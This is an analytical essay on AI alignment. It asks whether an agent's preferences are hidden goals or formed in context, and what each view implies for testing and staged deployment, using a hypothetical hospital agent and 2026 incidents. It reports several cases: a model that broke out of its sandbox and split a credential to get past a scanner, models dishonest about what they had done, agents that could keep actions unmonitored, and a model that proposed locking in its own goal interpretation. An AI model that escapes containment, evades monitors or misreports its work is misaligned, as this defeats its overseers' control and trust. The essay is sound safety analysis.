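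One measure in the first experiment complicates the conclusion that constructed preferences fade. Before choosing, students rated the importance of the aspects on which the job they later chose was worse at an average of 5.7 out of 8. This fell to 4.6 when they chose and was 4.8 a week later, which was not a significant recovery. Their liking for the job returned to normal, but they may have continued to discount its drawbacks. With so few students, it is hard to be sure.

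The constructed changes also magnified the students' existing leanings and did not reverse them. If the hospital agent leans slightly towards either leaving the rule alone or rewriting it, this kind of construction would make it more sure of that leaning as it decides.

Simon and colleagues explain the fading by comparing the mind to a network of connected units. Making a decision briefly changes how active the units are, whereas lasting preferences depend on the strength of the connections. They expect the effects to last longer when someone meets unfamiliar features or keeps returning to a decision. The students in their own experiments were considering imaginary jobs, and had no reason to return to their decisions because the story continued with both companies moving out of state. An AI that uses a new power every day, and sees its earlier decisions each time, is more like Hoeffler and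 Ariely's students than these.

### How an AI's first choice could last

In a language model, the words of the current conversation are like the activity in Simon and colleagues' network, and the model's parameters are like the strength of the network's connections. The analogy is loose, but if it holds, a preference formed in one conversation will normally disappear when the conversation ends.

*Alignment Is Not What a Model Has*, a forum post by an unaffiliated author, argues that a conversation partly creates a model's alignment instead of revealing it. On this account, a model might refuse a request at first and grant it several turns later because its role in the conversation has changed. The post gives no data, so its claim is best read as a hypothesis that experiments on longer conversations could test.

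A preference can outlast the conversation if the agent keeps notes. Suppose the hospital agent rewrites the rule while clearing up faults and writes in its memory file, "Glove fault resolved by updating the scoring rule." The note omits the circumstances that produced the decision, including the one manager's wording it depended on. When the next fault occurs, the agent reads the note and treats updating the rule as the normal way to deal with such faults.

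Other copies can also read the records. Suppose that every new copy sees a log of what earlier copies did, and that its training influences it as much as ten earlier cases would, of which nine left the rule alone and one rewrote it. The first copy then has a 10% chance of rewriting. Suppose also that the copies find precedent persuasive, so that each logged decision counts for as much as ten cases. If the first copy rewrote the rule, the chance that the next one does so is

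$$\frac{1 + 10}{10 + 10} = 55\%$$

If the first copy left the rule alone, the next one's chance of rewriting it is 1/20, or 5%. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. Averaged over many hospitals, the second copy still rewrites the rule 10% of the time, because a tenth of the hospitals have the 55% risk and the rest have the 5% risk. A developer who tested fresh copies without the log would measure 10% and be wrong about every hospital. If each logged decision counted for only one case, the risks would be 18% and 9%, much closer to the developer's estimate. The degree of path dependence therefore depends on how strong precedents are compared with the agent's initial tendencies.

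Training is the route that most resembles strengthening the connections. Developers often improve a model by training it on examples of its own successful work. Suppose the hospital agent rewrites its rule in 2% of sessions, and these sessions all score in the top tenth because the new rule awards more points. If the developers train the next version on the top tenth, rewriting will appear in a fifth of the examples. They will have made the behaviour much more common without choosing to, and the next version will show it without having to read a log.

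These mechanisms are possible, but none of the psychological experiments shows how strongly any of them operates in an AI. Developers also have some control over all three, which is not true of human memory. They can decide what an agent may write down, what other copies may read and which sessions go into training.

### Reasoning that finds a goal or makes one

An AI might also consolidate a preference by thinking about what it wants. The alignment researcher Seth Herd argues that capable systems will probably do this, even if they start out well behaved and hide nothing. He imagines a future version of Anthropic's Claude that has to keep asking what each step is for to do long tasks well. For example, it sorts product reviews to judge a product, and it judges the product because a user asked it to. The same habit can easily lead it to ask why it does what users request.

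Herd argues that a system can benefit from reasoning about its highest goals. Training leaves those goals implicit in the model's parameters, and therefore imprecise, and a system that misunderstands its goals is less likely to achieve them. One could object that an agent that wants to fetch coffee won't get any by wondering whether it should want coffee. Herd replies that clarifying a goal, like asking a customer what she meant, is different from replacing it.

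Herd thinks the conclusions a system reaches about its goals are hard to predict. The system could decide that its goal is to be helpful in the way its developers intended. It could decide that "helpfulness" means following whatever instructions are in front of it, or that it can supply its own goals without any people. It might also think about how its values would apply if it ran the world, a situation far from anything in its training. Once it notices that its goals compete for time and resources, it has a reason to rank them and to stop its later self from changing the ranking. An accidental conclusion could then last because the system protects it.

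Herd doesn't expect ordinary training to reliably prevent a model from changing its goals halfway through a task. Training discourages such changes only when the model attempts them, so the pressure weakens as attempts become rare. This may leave the model's resistance barely adequate for the situations in training. Herd says he is uncertain, and the direct evidence is thin. In one long conversation, he used leading questions to get Claude Opus 4.1 to examine its goals, and it proposed, partly unprompted, that it should prevent future changes in how it interpreted them. Herd supplied much of the argument, so we can't infer from this one conversation how often a model would reach that conclusion alone.

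Herd's argument is compatible with two different accounts of what the reasoning does. It might reveal a goal that was already implicit in the parameters, in which case his scenario is a version of the smile-counter's story in which the AI doesn't know its own goal until it investigates. Or the parameters might fit several goals equally well, so that the reasoning creates the system's goal by picking one.

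Repeating the reasoning would help show whether the agent discovered its goal or constructed it. Developers could ask one fresh copy of the hospital agent to start with why the managers want cheap supplies, and another to start with who is entitled to set the rule. The first might conclude that its real purpose is to keep the wards safe, and that the rule is a poor guide to this. The second might conclude that its real purpose is to carry out the managers' decisions. If the copies' conclusions depended on where they started, and they then held to them, it would be misleading to say that each had discovered its goal. The discovery account would be more plausible if every starting point led to the same conclusion.

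Agreement among copies wouldn't prove that the goal had been guiding the agent before. The arguments themselves could have persuaded every copy, much as one book can persuade many students who had no previous opinion. This makes little difference for predicting the agent, though. If reasoning always leads to the same conclusion, developers can learn that conclusion by having copies reason in advance, although, as already noted, this risks prompting an agent to form a preference it then wants to hide. If reasoning leads to different conclusions, developers can learn only how often each one occurs.

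### Many separate choices against one shared goal

How dangerous this unpredictability is depends on how often the AI meets the option. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that an AI has a hidden goal of rewriting its rule, which it will act on at the first safe opportunity. The risk that it rewrites the rule is then 10%, however many opportunities it gets. Now suppose instead that the AI constructs its preference afresh each time, with a 0.1% chance of a bad choice. If the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one bad choice in $n$ encounters is

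$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

At the first encounter, the AI that constructs its preferences is a hundred times safer than the AI with the hidden goal. But each encounter gives it another chance to go wrong, so its cumulative risk passes 10% at the 106th encounter and reaches about 63% at the 1,000th. More encounters don't add to the risk from the AI with the hidden goal, because it has either gone wrong already or never will.

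This calculation changes if first choices last. If the AI follows its first choice exactly from then on, a thousand encounters involve only one random draw. The chance that it ever chooses badly is then 0.1%, but if its first choice is bad, it will choose badly every time.

| Over 1,000 encounters | Chance of at least one bad choice | Average number of bad choices | Average number when there are any |
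|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal, present with probability 10% | 10% | 100 | 1,000 |
| A fresh construction each time | 63% | 1 | 1.6 |
| A first construction that all later choices follow | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 |

Consolidation doesn't change the average number of bad choices, but it concentrates them in rare cases where every choice is bad. If a single bad choice would be catastrophic, consolidation makes the AI much safer, because the danger comes from making a new choice each time. If people can repair one bad choice but not a thousand, consolidation is the greater danger. The argument that first encounters are dangerous because their results stick is therefore right only about harm that becomes irreparable when repeated. The number of separate memories also matters. If the agents at a thousand hospitals each settled on their own first choice, there would be a 63% chance that at least one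 settled on rewriting.

Construction also has the advantage that managers are more likely to be able to reverse an unplanned change. If they caught and reversed 99% of these changes, the chance that any would go uncorrected over 1,000 encounters would be about 1%. An agent with a hidden goal would time its actions to avoid being caught, so the managers couldn't expect the same success against it.

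The comparison reverses when the harm requires many copies acting together. Suppose that taking control of the purchasing system requires at least 51 of 100 copies of the hospital agent. If there is a 10% chance that all the copies share a goal of taking control, the risk is 10%. If each copy instead constructs its own preference and has an independent 10% chance of choosing to take control, the chance that at least 51 do so is less than one in $10^{24}$. Even if each copy had a 40% chance, the risk would be under 2%.

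As with the ten copies that had to keep quiet, these tiny numbers hold only if the copies choose independently. Suppose that one wording in ten makes every copy choose badly, and that the developers send all 100 copies the same instructions. The risk is 10% again, as high as with a shared goal, although no copy had any goal in advance. Even a 1% chance that some message makes all the copies choose badly puts the risk at about 1%, however unlikely they are to all go wrong separately. A log of precedents, a shared memory or training on the same sessions, which can make a first choice last, would also make the copies' choices less independent.

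So developers can't judge how much danger they face from the probability that a single AI will choose badly once. They also need to know how many such choices AIs will make, whether those choices are linked, and how many bad ones it takes to do lasting harm. The probabilities here are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the corresponding figures for a real AI with a dangerous power.

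### Fixed ingredients and chosen wording

The argument for worry is weaker if an AI builds its preferences from stable materials. Ariely and colleagues' students could be led to offer a wide range of prices, but hardly any valued the trackball above the keyboard. Language models' broad priorities also tend to carry over between tasks. An agent might have no settled view about the scoring file but still refuse, in any context, to help with something that would kill patients. In the injuries example, wording matters only between 10 and 100, and more training on difficult cases might narrow that range.

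This reply is partly right, but the range is likely to be widest where the worry is most serious. An agent that gains a new power over other people's decisions must weigh considerations it has rarely had to compare, such as a large benefit to patients and a loss of control by the managers. The ingredients can also be stable but bad. For example, if the agent cares little in every context about whether people keep control, narrowing the range only makes it take control more reliably.

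A developer can also choose the wording. In the example built on Dietrich and List's model, the hospital agent overrides its managers only when its task mentions nothing but the gloves. If an instruction in every session reminded the agent that the managers decide about the rule, the agent would leave the rule alone whatever its task. If the reminder cut the chance of a bad choice from 0.1% to 0.001% per encounter, the risk of at least one bad choice over 1,000 encounters would fall from 63% to about 1%.

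However, a developer controls only the beginning of a long task. After several hours, the agent may be working mostly from complaints, emails and its own notes, and the reminder may have lost much of its influence. A common instruction also gives all copies the same framing, so if it contains a mistake, such as a sentence that the agent can read as permission to fix the rule, they will all encounter it at once. Uniform wording makes bad choices rarer but more likely to happen together, so it protects best against harms that a single copy can do.

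### Rejecting only the options that arrive

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligent AI would use its power to create a world that satisfies those drives but that humans would find worthless. The worry about construction is similar, because strange drives could also make an AI's judgments about new options unpredictable. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, agrees that the drives may well be strange, but denies that strangeness alone is enough for disaster.

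Carlsmith argues that developers only need an AI that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to go rogue on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. They don't need one they would trust to shape the whole future. If the AI responds oddly to one of those inputs, it may do something weird without seeking power. He compares this to software that recognises cats, which can make mistakes no human would make because it recognises cats differently from humans, but can still be reliable enough to use on new photographs.

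He makes the same point with an invented concept, "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout an AI's training but differs from it in some unusual cases. An AI that cares about schmonesty will sometimes surprise us, but it won't necessarily lie when it matters, just as two honest people can disagree about far-fetched examples and both be trustworthy in an emergency.

Carlsmith also thinks that errors in an AI's values matter less when it rejects bad options than when it pursues good outcomes. Searching for the best possible outcome exposes flaws in the AI's idea of what is good, just as searching for the most cat-like image possible would expose flaws in a program's idea of a cat. An AI that rules out certain actions only has to sort the options in front of it. Such an AI would also have less reason to lock in its own preferences, which is what Herd fears. If it refuses to disobey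 now, even when obeying will lead developers to make it disobedient later, it isn't trying to protect its future obedience at any cost.

Applied to construction, this is a strong reply to the idea that any variation in an AI's choices is alarming. Variation in the hospital agent's choices, such as preferring different glove suppliers on different days, matters only if it leads the agent to take control of something it shouldn't in a situation it actually meets. Carlsmith also notes that dangerous situations needn't look very different from those in training. If developers check a random sample of an agent's work and continue training it on the results, the remaining cases are dangerous only because nobody is checking them, and the agent may be unable to tell them apart from the checked ones. In that case, a test doesn't necessarily leave out the feature that matters.

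He also expects that if a few copies go rogue on strange inputs, developers can use the many others to help deal with the problem. This works well when copies fail independently, but a shared instruction or log could make many fail at once, leaving developers with few reliable copies.

The comparison with cat recognition is misleading in one respect. A program that mislabels one photograph in a thousand is still useful, but an AI that took one catastrophic opportunity in a thousand would be a disaster given enough opportunities. Carlsmith accepts that AIs would need to be far more reliable than image classifiers, and that strange motives make an AI's behaviour harder to predict. He also says that his reply gives no extra reassurance about AIs that fake good behaviour, or about getting the decisive cases right on the first try. He would still prefer not to rely on strange motives at all in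 a superintelligent AI.

His reply also depends on how much weight the AI gives to refusing control. Carlsmith doubts that developers should give an AI absolute prohibitions, because an AI with an absolute rule against lying might become obsessed with tiny chances that something it says is a lie. He therefore expects refusal to have a finite weight, which developers must make large enough to outweigh the attractions of power but not so large that the AI becomes useless. If the AI constructs that weight in context, a request about torn gloves could reduce it just when the AI could rewrite its rule. The AI can safely construct its other preferences only if its refusal to take control keeps enough weight in every situation where it could take control.

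## What each view recommends for staged deployment

Developers have to decide when to give an AI more power before anyone knows how it forms its preferences. They usually do this through staged deployment, widening a system's access, autonomy or tools step by step and checking its behaviour between steps. For example, the hospital's managers could let their agent read its scoring file in January, propose changes to it in March and edit it in June. Staged deployment works only if good behaviour at one step is evidence of good behaviour at the next. A manager who fears that the agent has a hidden goal should interpret a clean record differently from one who fears that it will form its preferences on the spot, and should want different checks.

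### Counting clean tests

Suppose the managers think there is a 10% chance that the agent has a hidden goal of controlling its own rule. Suppose also that each test would expose such a goal half the time, independently of the other tests. After $n$ clean tests, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the goal exists as

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5^n}{0.1 \times 0.5^n + 0.9}$$

If an agent with the goal would pass each test half the time, ten clean tests lower the probability that it has the goal from 10% to about 0.01%. But if it would conceal the goal perfectly, it would pass every test, and the probability would stay at 10% however long the testing went on.

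The managers wouldn't know which kind of agent they had. Suppose one in five hidden goals is perfectly concealed. Ten clean tests would then reduce the 10% chance of a hidden goal to about 2.2%. Ten thousand more would leave it there, because tests can't expose the hidden goals that remain. A few good tests therefore reduce this danger nearly as much as any number could.

If the agent constructs its preference in context, the managers need to estimate a rate instead: how often would it choose badly? An agent that chooses badly with probability $p$ passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians commonly report the largest $p$ that would still produce such a clean record one time in twenty, which is

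$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 300 clean tests this upper bound is about 1%, but it applies only to the framings the managers tested. If 5% of the agent's real encounters with the option happen under other framings, the agent could choose badly in all of them, so the overall bound is $0.95 \times 1\% + 5\%$, or about 6%. More tests of the same kind can't push it below 5%.

| Clean tests | Chance of a hidden goal that each test exposes half the time | Chance of a perfectly concealed goal | Most bad choices to expect in tested framings | Most bad choices to expect in all real use |
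|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 10% | 26% | 30% |
| 300 | almost 0 | 10% | 1% | 6% |
| 3,000 | almost 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 5.1% |

The hidden-goal figures are probabilities that a hidden goal exists, while the other columns give limits on how often something happens. An agent that chose badly 1% of the time would do so about ten times in a thousand uses, so even the 300 clean tests are reassuring only about mistakes that managers can undo.

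The bound also depends on what counts as a separate test. Suppose the managers ran each of ten wordings 30 times. If the agent nearly always gives the same answer to the same wording, these 300 runs provide little more evidence than ten would, and the bound is closer to 26% than to 1%. To get the 1% bound, they would need 300 wordings drawn from the requests that nurses and managers send.

### Searching for the goal itself

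On the hidden-goal view, developers should soon stop repeating behavioural tests and look for evidence that a deceiver can't easily fake. They could audit the agent, using access that users lack, such as its training data, private reasoning and internal activity. They could also use interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numbers represent. Suppose an audit would find a hidden goal 80% of the time and would wrongly report one in 5% of loyal agents. A clean audit would then cut the managers' 10% suspicion to about 2.3%, even if the agent behaved perfectly throughout. Repeating the same audit would help much less, since a method that missed a goal once would probably miss it again. Auditors should therefore use methods that fail for different reasons.

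In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, the computer scientist Benjamin Plaut doubts that anyone can simply read off an AI's goal. An agent could write harmless reasoning while planning to deceive. Its internal state offers some insights, but piecing them together into a coherent goal takes a lot of interpretation, and he thinks an agent's "true internal goal" may not even be a coherent concept. The difficulty is worse if the agent constructs its preference in context, because auditors would be searching for something that doesn't exist yet. A clean audit would then be almost no evidence about which preference the agent will construct, even though it is strong evidence against a hidden goal.

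Someone who fears a hidden goal would withhold the dangerous option until audits are good enough to detect one. This protects people whatever the AI's motives are. Expanding the AI's options in small steps protects them less, because a patient deceiver can behave well until a step is large enough to exploit. Small steps do help against a bad goal that the AI isn't hiding. For example, the smile-counting AI revealed its goal by tickling people long before it could distribute heroin.

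### Managing the first use

Someone who worries that AI systems construct their preferences from context has more reason to favor small steps. A small step changes few things at once, so if the agent chooses badly, its managers can trace the choice to its circumstances and reverse it. The calculations also show that variety matters more than repetition in testing. The most effective measure may be to change deployment conditions to match the existing tests.

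The managers can do this by deciding in advance when the agent may use its new permission. For example, they might allow it only on weekday mornings, in sessions that open with a fixed instruction and contain no unresolved complaints about gloves. If these limits cut the share of encounters outside the tested framings from 5% to 1%, the overall bound falls from 6% to 2% without any extra tests.

They would also limit what the agent carries forward. An agent may treat one choice as a precedent, so its notes about the first few uses should either be deleted or record the circumstances as well as the result. For example, "Rule updated because the ward manager asked for it, approved by the finance director" is safer for another copy to read than "rule updated".

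These measures still leave some situations that nobody foresaw, which are the main focus of Plaut's research agenda. He argues that no training can cover every situation, and that the training data sometimes doesn't determine the right action. Suppose a robot learns to make coffee on a worktop that is always clear, and then someone leaves a vase there. Everything the robot learned is compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. Plaut proposes that an AI should recognise when it is in an unfamiliar situation, act cautiously and ask a person for help.

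If the hospital agent reliably stopped and asked when it was outside the tested framings, the gain would be large. For example, if it did so in four out of five such encounters, only 1% of all encounters would be both untested and unsupervised, and the overall bound would again be about 2%.

### Whether an agent can tell when to ask

Plaut's own experiments suggest that it is hard for an AI to recognise unfamiliar situations. He and his collaborators used CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the coin was moved, the AI jumped over it and continued to the wall. The researchers then let the AI hand control to a more competent player, and compared several methods for deciding when it should. Two simple methods worked best. One handed over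 control whenever the AI assigned a low probability to its preferred move. The other did so at random moments, so an AI that had been playing for a long time would probably have handed over control. More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than choosing levels at random.

Plaut suggests that the detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than the ones they usually have to notice. The random method worked only because heading for the wall wasted time and did no other harm. Waiting for an AI to take suspiciously long does not protect against a wrong action that is quick and irreversible.

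Plaut got better results with language models. In another project he describes, 12 models used tools to carry out 144 simulated tasks, and another model scored their work from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. Telling the models they must quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences, or needed more information to act safely, raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. The experiment can't show whether quitting made the difference or whether any reminder about safety would have done the same. It is also an example of wording changing what agents do, this time for the better, though the instruction also informed the models that leaving a task unfinished was acceptable.

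Some evidence suggests that language models have a usable sense of their own uncertainty. Plaut and his collaborators tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer helped predict whether it was right, especially in more capable models. But that finding concerns facts, and an agent could be quite certain of a preference that it would reverse under different wording. In the example built on Dietrich and List's model, the hospital agent has no close call to report when only better gloves count for it. It has also cleared hundreds of glove faults before, and only the permission is new.

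The managers would therefore do better to tie the pause to the agent's use of the permission. The purchasing software could stop the agent the first time it tries to edit the file, however sure the agent is, and send the request to a person.

Plaut also reports mathematical results about cautious learning. They start from a problem in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, so an agent that can learn only by trying the actions finds out too late which is which. If the agent can ask a mentor in unfamiliar situations, Plaut and his colleagues prove that it can approach the mentor's performance while asking less and less often. Without a mentor, it can start from a safe fallback, such as doing nothing, and gradually widen the region in which it acts. This resembles staged deployment, except that the agent decides when to move to the next stage.

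Both proofs assume that the agent can measure how similar a new situation is to familiar ones, and that similar situations call for similar behaviour or carry similar rewards. Context-dependent construction threatens both assumptions. If two nearly identical requests lead the agent to opposite choices, then acting can be safe in one situation and disastrous in the other, and gradually widening deployment can reach the disastrous one without warning.

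Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He intends the method to be part of training, so that the agent is unsure of its true objective and has a reason to ask. If an agent already has a settled goal and hides it, a lack of questions is not evidence that it is aligned.

### Where the two sets of advice conflict

Testers who want to find a latent preference have to ask about options the agent doesn't have, such as "If you could edit your scoring rule, what would you change?" An agent with a hidden goal might reveal it in its answer, but the question may also lead an agent with no view to form one. Testers can still ask, as long as the new preference doesn't persist after the conversation. They can put the question to a copy, read the answer and delete the copy. If the deployed agent has months of notes, they should copy those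 too, because a blank copy would lack any preferences the notes had helped to form.

This arrangement stops working if the transcripts go into training. A developer who sees a copy choose to rewrite the rule will want to train the next version not to. On the construction view, that training may only teach the model a better answer to one more framing. On the hidden-goal view, it may teach an agent which answers to avoid. The correction could reduce one danger and increase the other, and later test results would look equally good either way.

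Keeping circumstances constant makes a constructed preference more predictable, but it also makes it easier for a deceptive agent to tell when people are watching. If every supervised session opens with the same reminder about who controls the rule, a session without the reminder is probably unsupervised. A partial solution is to open every real use with the reminder, supervised or not, and to vary when managers check. The agent would then face the option in familiar circumstances without knowing which uses managers will review.

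A successful step is also stronger evidence on one view than on the other. Suppose an agent behaves well for a year with small permissions. A manager who worries that the agent constructs its preferences as it chooses now has a year of evidence about how it chooses, as long as the next permission is similar. A manager who worries that the agent is a patient deceiver has learned little and has given it a year of trust and access. Both managers could reasonably rely on the record to grant another reversible permission, but not one they couldn't take back.

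### Agents that recognise a test

Both kinds of test lose value when the agent can tell that it is in one. OpenAI researchers found that a model reasoned more about feedback and oversight as training proceeded, across safety tests, ability tests and games. On its alignment research site, OpenAI calls this "metagaming", after tabletop game players who use knowledge from outside the story. The term covers such reasoning in real use as well as in tests. The researchers don't regard it as harmful in itself, but an AI would need it to get around monitoring.

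Suppose the hospital agent recognises 40% of its tests and, if it has a hidden goal, never reveals it in a test it recognises. A test that would otherwise expose the goal half the time then does so only 30% of the time. Ten clean tests lower the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to 0.3%, instead of to 0.01%. If the agent recognises every test, the chance stays at 10%.

If an agent constructs its preferences, believing that it is being tested can affect which preferences it constructs, and it usually lacks that belief in real use. Tests it recognises therefore show how it behaves when it believes it is being tested, not how it behaves in real use. If it recognises 120 of 300 clean tests, the other 180 support an upper bound of about 1.7% on its failure rate, instead of 1%. If it recognises all 300, they don't support any bound on its behaviour in real use.

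The two explanations predict different errors, though. A deceiver behaves better in tests than in real use. An agent with no hidden goal might behave worse in tests, perhaps because it decides that nobody will get hurt, or because the test directs its attention to scoring. Testers could give copies of the system the same harmless task, telling some that it is a test and others that it is real. If the copies that believe they are being tested consistently behave better, that would suggest concealment, while a mix of better and worse behavior would suggest framing. Neither pattern would be conclusive, since a loyal agent may also be more careful when someone is checking.

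It may become harder to measure how often models recognise tests. OpenAI warns that metagaming might not remain legible in a model's written reasoning as training continues. A falling count could therefore mean that the model recognises fewer tests, or that it has stopped writing about them. In September 2026, OpenAI nonetheless recommended that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This rule is sensible on either view, provided that developers don't then train the model to stop mentioning tests.

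### Learning from real use

In 2026, developers widened, narrowed and sometimes withdrew their models' powers in public, which allows a comparison between these recommendations and what companies did.

The clearest case of learning from limited use is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). The company had given some employees access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one internal evaluation, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. It had been told to post the result only to Slack, but the public project it was working on asked contributors to submit results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this stage, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, found one and submitted the result publicly.

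In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled it while the program ran. It was open about this in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

These failures look like Yudkowsky's problem of wider options, since persistence gave the model choices that earlier models had never reached. They don't look much like a treacherous turn, because a model hiding a plan wouldn't have explained it to the user. It is harder to tell whether the model had a fixed tendency to finish every task by any means or whether the project's instructions outweighed the user's in that session. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by rerunning the task without the project's instructions, or with the user's instruction repeated near the end.

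OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and gave users more control. It had found that its models became worse at remembering their instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to do this. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it, since each step may look acceptable while the sequence does not. When the researchers replayed a small set of earlier episodes, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the researchers judged all the ones the safeguards missed to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited access.

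Someone worried about constructed preferences would recommend most of this. Limited use samples framings that testers didn't think of, and OpenAI itself concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Training the model to remember instructions keeps the circumstances of a late choice closer to those of an early one. However, the replays were of failures that had already happened, so they measured the monitor on known framings. OpenAI also notes that the model wouldn't necessarily attempt the same bad action each time, because of randomness and differences in the rebuilt environment, so a clean replay could be partly due to luck.

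In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers who keep patching the latest marginal problem are "sitting on a time bomb". He is right if the patches teach a model with a bad goal to avoid the behaviour that revealed the goal. But if each failure has its own local cause, fixing failures one at a time is a reasonable way to reduce them, and it becomes dangerous only when the next failure is too large to learn from. The July account can't show which is happening, because incidents would fall in either case.

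### Holding options back

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI took more of the measures that the hidden-goal view recommends. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in August the company held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and used smaller runs to collect more evidence of alignment. A developer could want that evidence on either view, but it carries over to the larger run only if the larger model forms its preferences in the same way as the smaller one. The smaller runs would not reveal a model that becomes competent at deception only at the larger scale.

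In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October without internet access (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Cutting off the internet removes a whole class of options, so it works equally well whether the model is following a plan or acting on impulse.

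The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to OpenAI's flagship model, is more ambiguous. According to the Wall Street Journal account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. Withholding it fits the hidden-goal view, but the faults had shown up in tests, which a model good at deception would have passed. The failure to ask permission is closer to what concerns Plaut.

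OpenAI hopes to train GPT-6.1 Astra's base model further and build future GPT-6 models from it. If Astra's faults come from a tendency that the base model has in every context, more training might hide that tendency, so researchers would want to audit the successor for the specific dishonesty they saw in Astra. If the faults appeared only in certain kinds of task, researchers would want to know whether new tasks bring them back. Passing the tests that Astra failed wouldn't be enough to answer either question.

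Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic has postponed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and will keep each new frontier model from working on later ones for the first 14 days. Chief executive Dario Amodei, who announced the measures on 30 November, had himself recommended 60 to 90 days. Waiting does nothing about a hidden goal unless auditors use the time. On the construction view, the dangerous new option is building a successor, and after two weeks of being watched on other work, the model will still be doing that for the first time on day 15. The developers would learn more if they spent part of the wait giving the model small, isolated pieces of that work under close review.

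### Arguments and inspectors

Staged deployment also needs someone to decide whether the evidence is good enough for the next step. Aviation and nuclear power companies make this decision with the help of safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration, since each new level of ability makes AI models complex in ways that are hard to foresee.

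The words "in a given context" matter if AIs construct their preferences, because an argument about a model in a sandbox then doesn't automatically apply to the same model in a hospital. The Indian Express points out that the September guidelines covered reinforcement learning and excluded internal and external deployment. Some of the guidelines would help against a deceptive model, such as storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and keeping automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning so that it doesn't learn to disguise it.

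OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research in sandboxes, internal use by employees and external release, with a safety review before each advance. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on containment because it can't yet rely on the model's alignment, which becomes more important as access widens. This order is hard to avoid, but much of the evidence for alignment then comes from sandboxes, while the company needs that evidence most outside them. Internal use helps to narrow the gap because employees give the model ordinary work with ordinary distractions.

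External inspectors could check whether a safety case matches what happens inside the company. In September, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators in AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly supported him, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR, the organisation that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by late November Amodei was calling for a law that would give evaluators access like an employee's and let regulators block both internal and commercial use.

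This access would suit the hidden-goal view best, because outsiders could examine training records and internal activity that public tests don't cover. It would also help under the construction view if the evaluators looked at ordinary sessions, where they could find framings that the company's tests had missed. According to The Straits Times, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness at OpenAI that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

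The most ambitious proposal so far would base the stages on the models' abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (dated 30 November by Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They would set these thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. The first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the model.

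Good monitoring helps on either view because it can catch both impulsive and planned acts. But thresholds based on ability address only one way an AI can gain new options. The hospital agent became able to edit its scoring file because an administrator updated some software, and its perplexity was the same that evening as it had been that morning.

### The hospital agent, step by step

Managers of a staged deployment can act before deciding which view is right. They can order the steps so that each uses the evidence available at that point, and grant irrevocable permissions last.

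| Step | New permission | What the managers need first | If the agent chooses badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the scoring rule | Answers from discarded copies under many framings | Nothing changes on the wards |
| 2 | Propose a new rule | A fixed form and opening instruction | A manager rejects the proposal |
| 3 | Edit the rule for one ward, with a day's delay | Several hundred acceptable proposals, and an automatic pause on first use | A manager cancels the edit |
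| 4 | Edit the rule for the whole hospital at once | Clean audits by different methods, and a good record at step 3 | A manager restores the old rule, after some harm |
| 5 | Change who may edit or restore the rule | Evidence that no current test or audit provides | Perhaps nobody can reverse it |

Before step 1, testers give copies of the agent its notes from deployment and ask each copy about the file while it handles a different request, such as a complaint about gloves, an inspection of the controls or a budget review. Some copies also get a real chance to request access through a form, because an agent that would fill in the form already wants control. The testers then delete the copies and keep the transcripts out of training.

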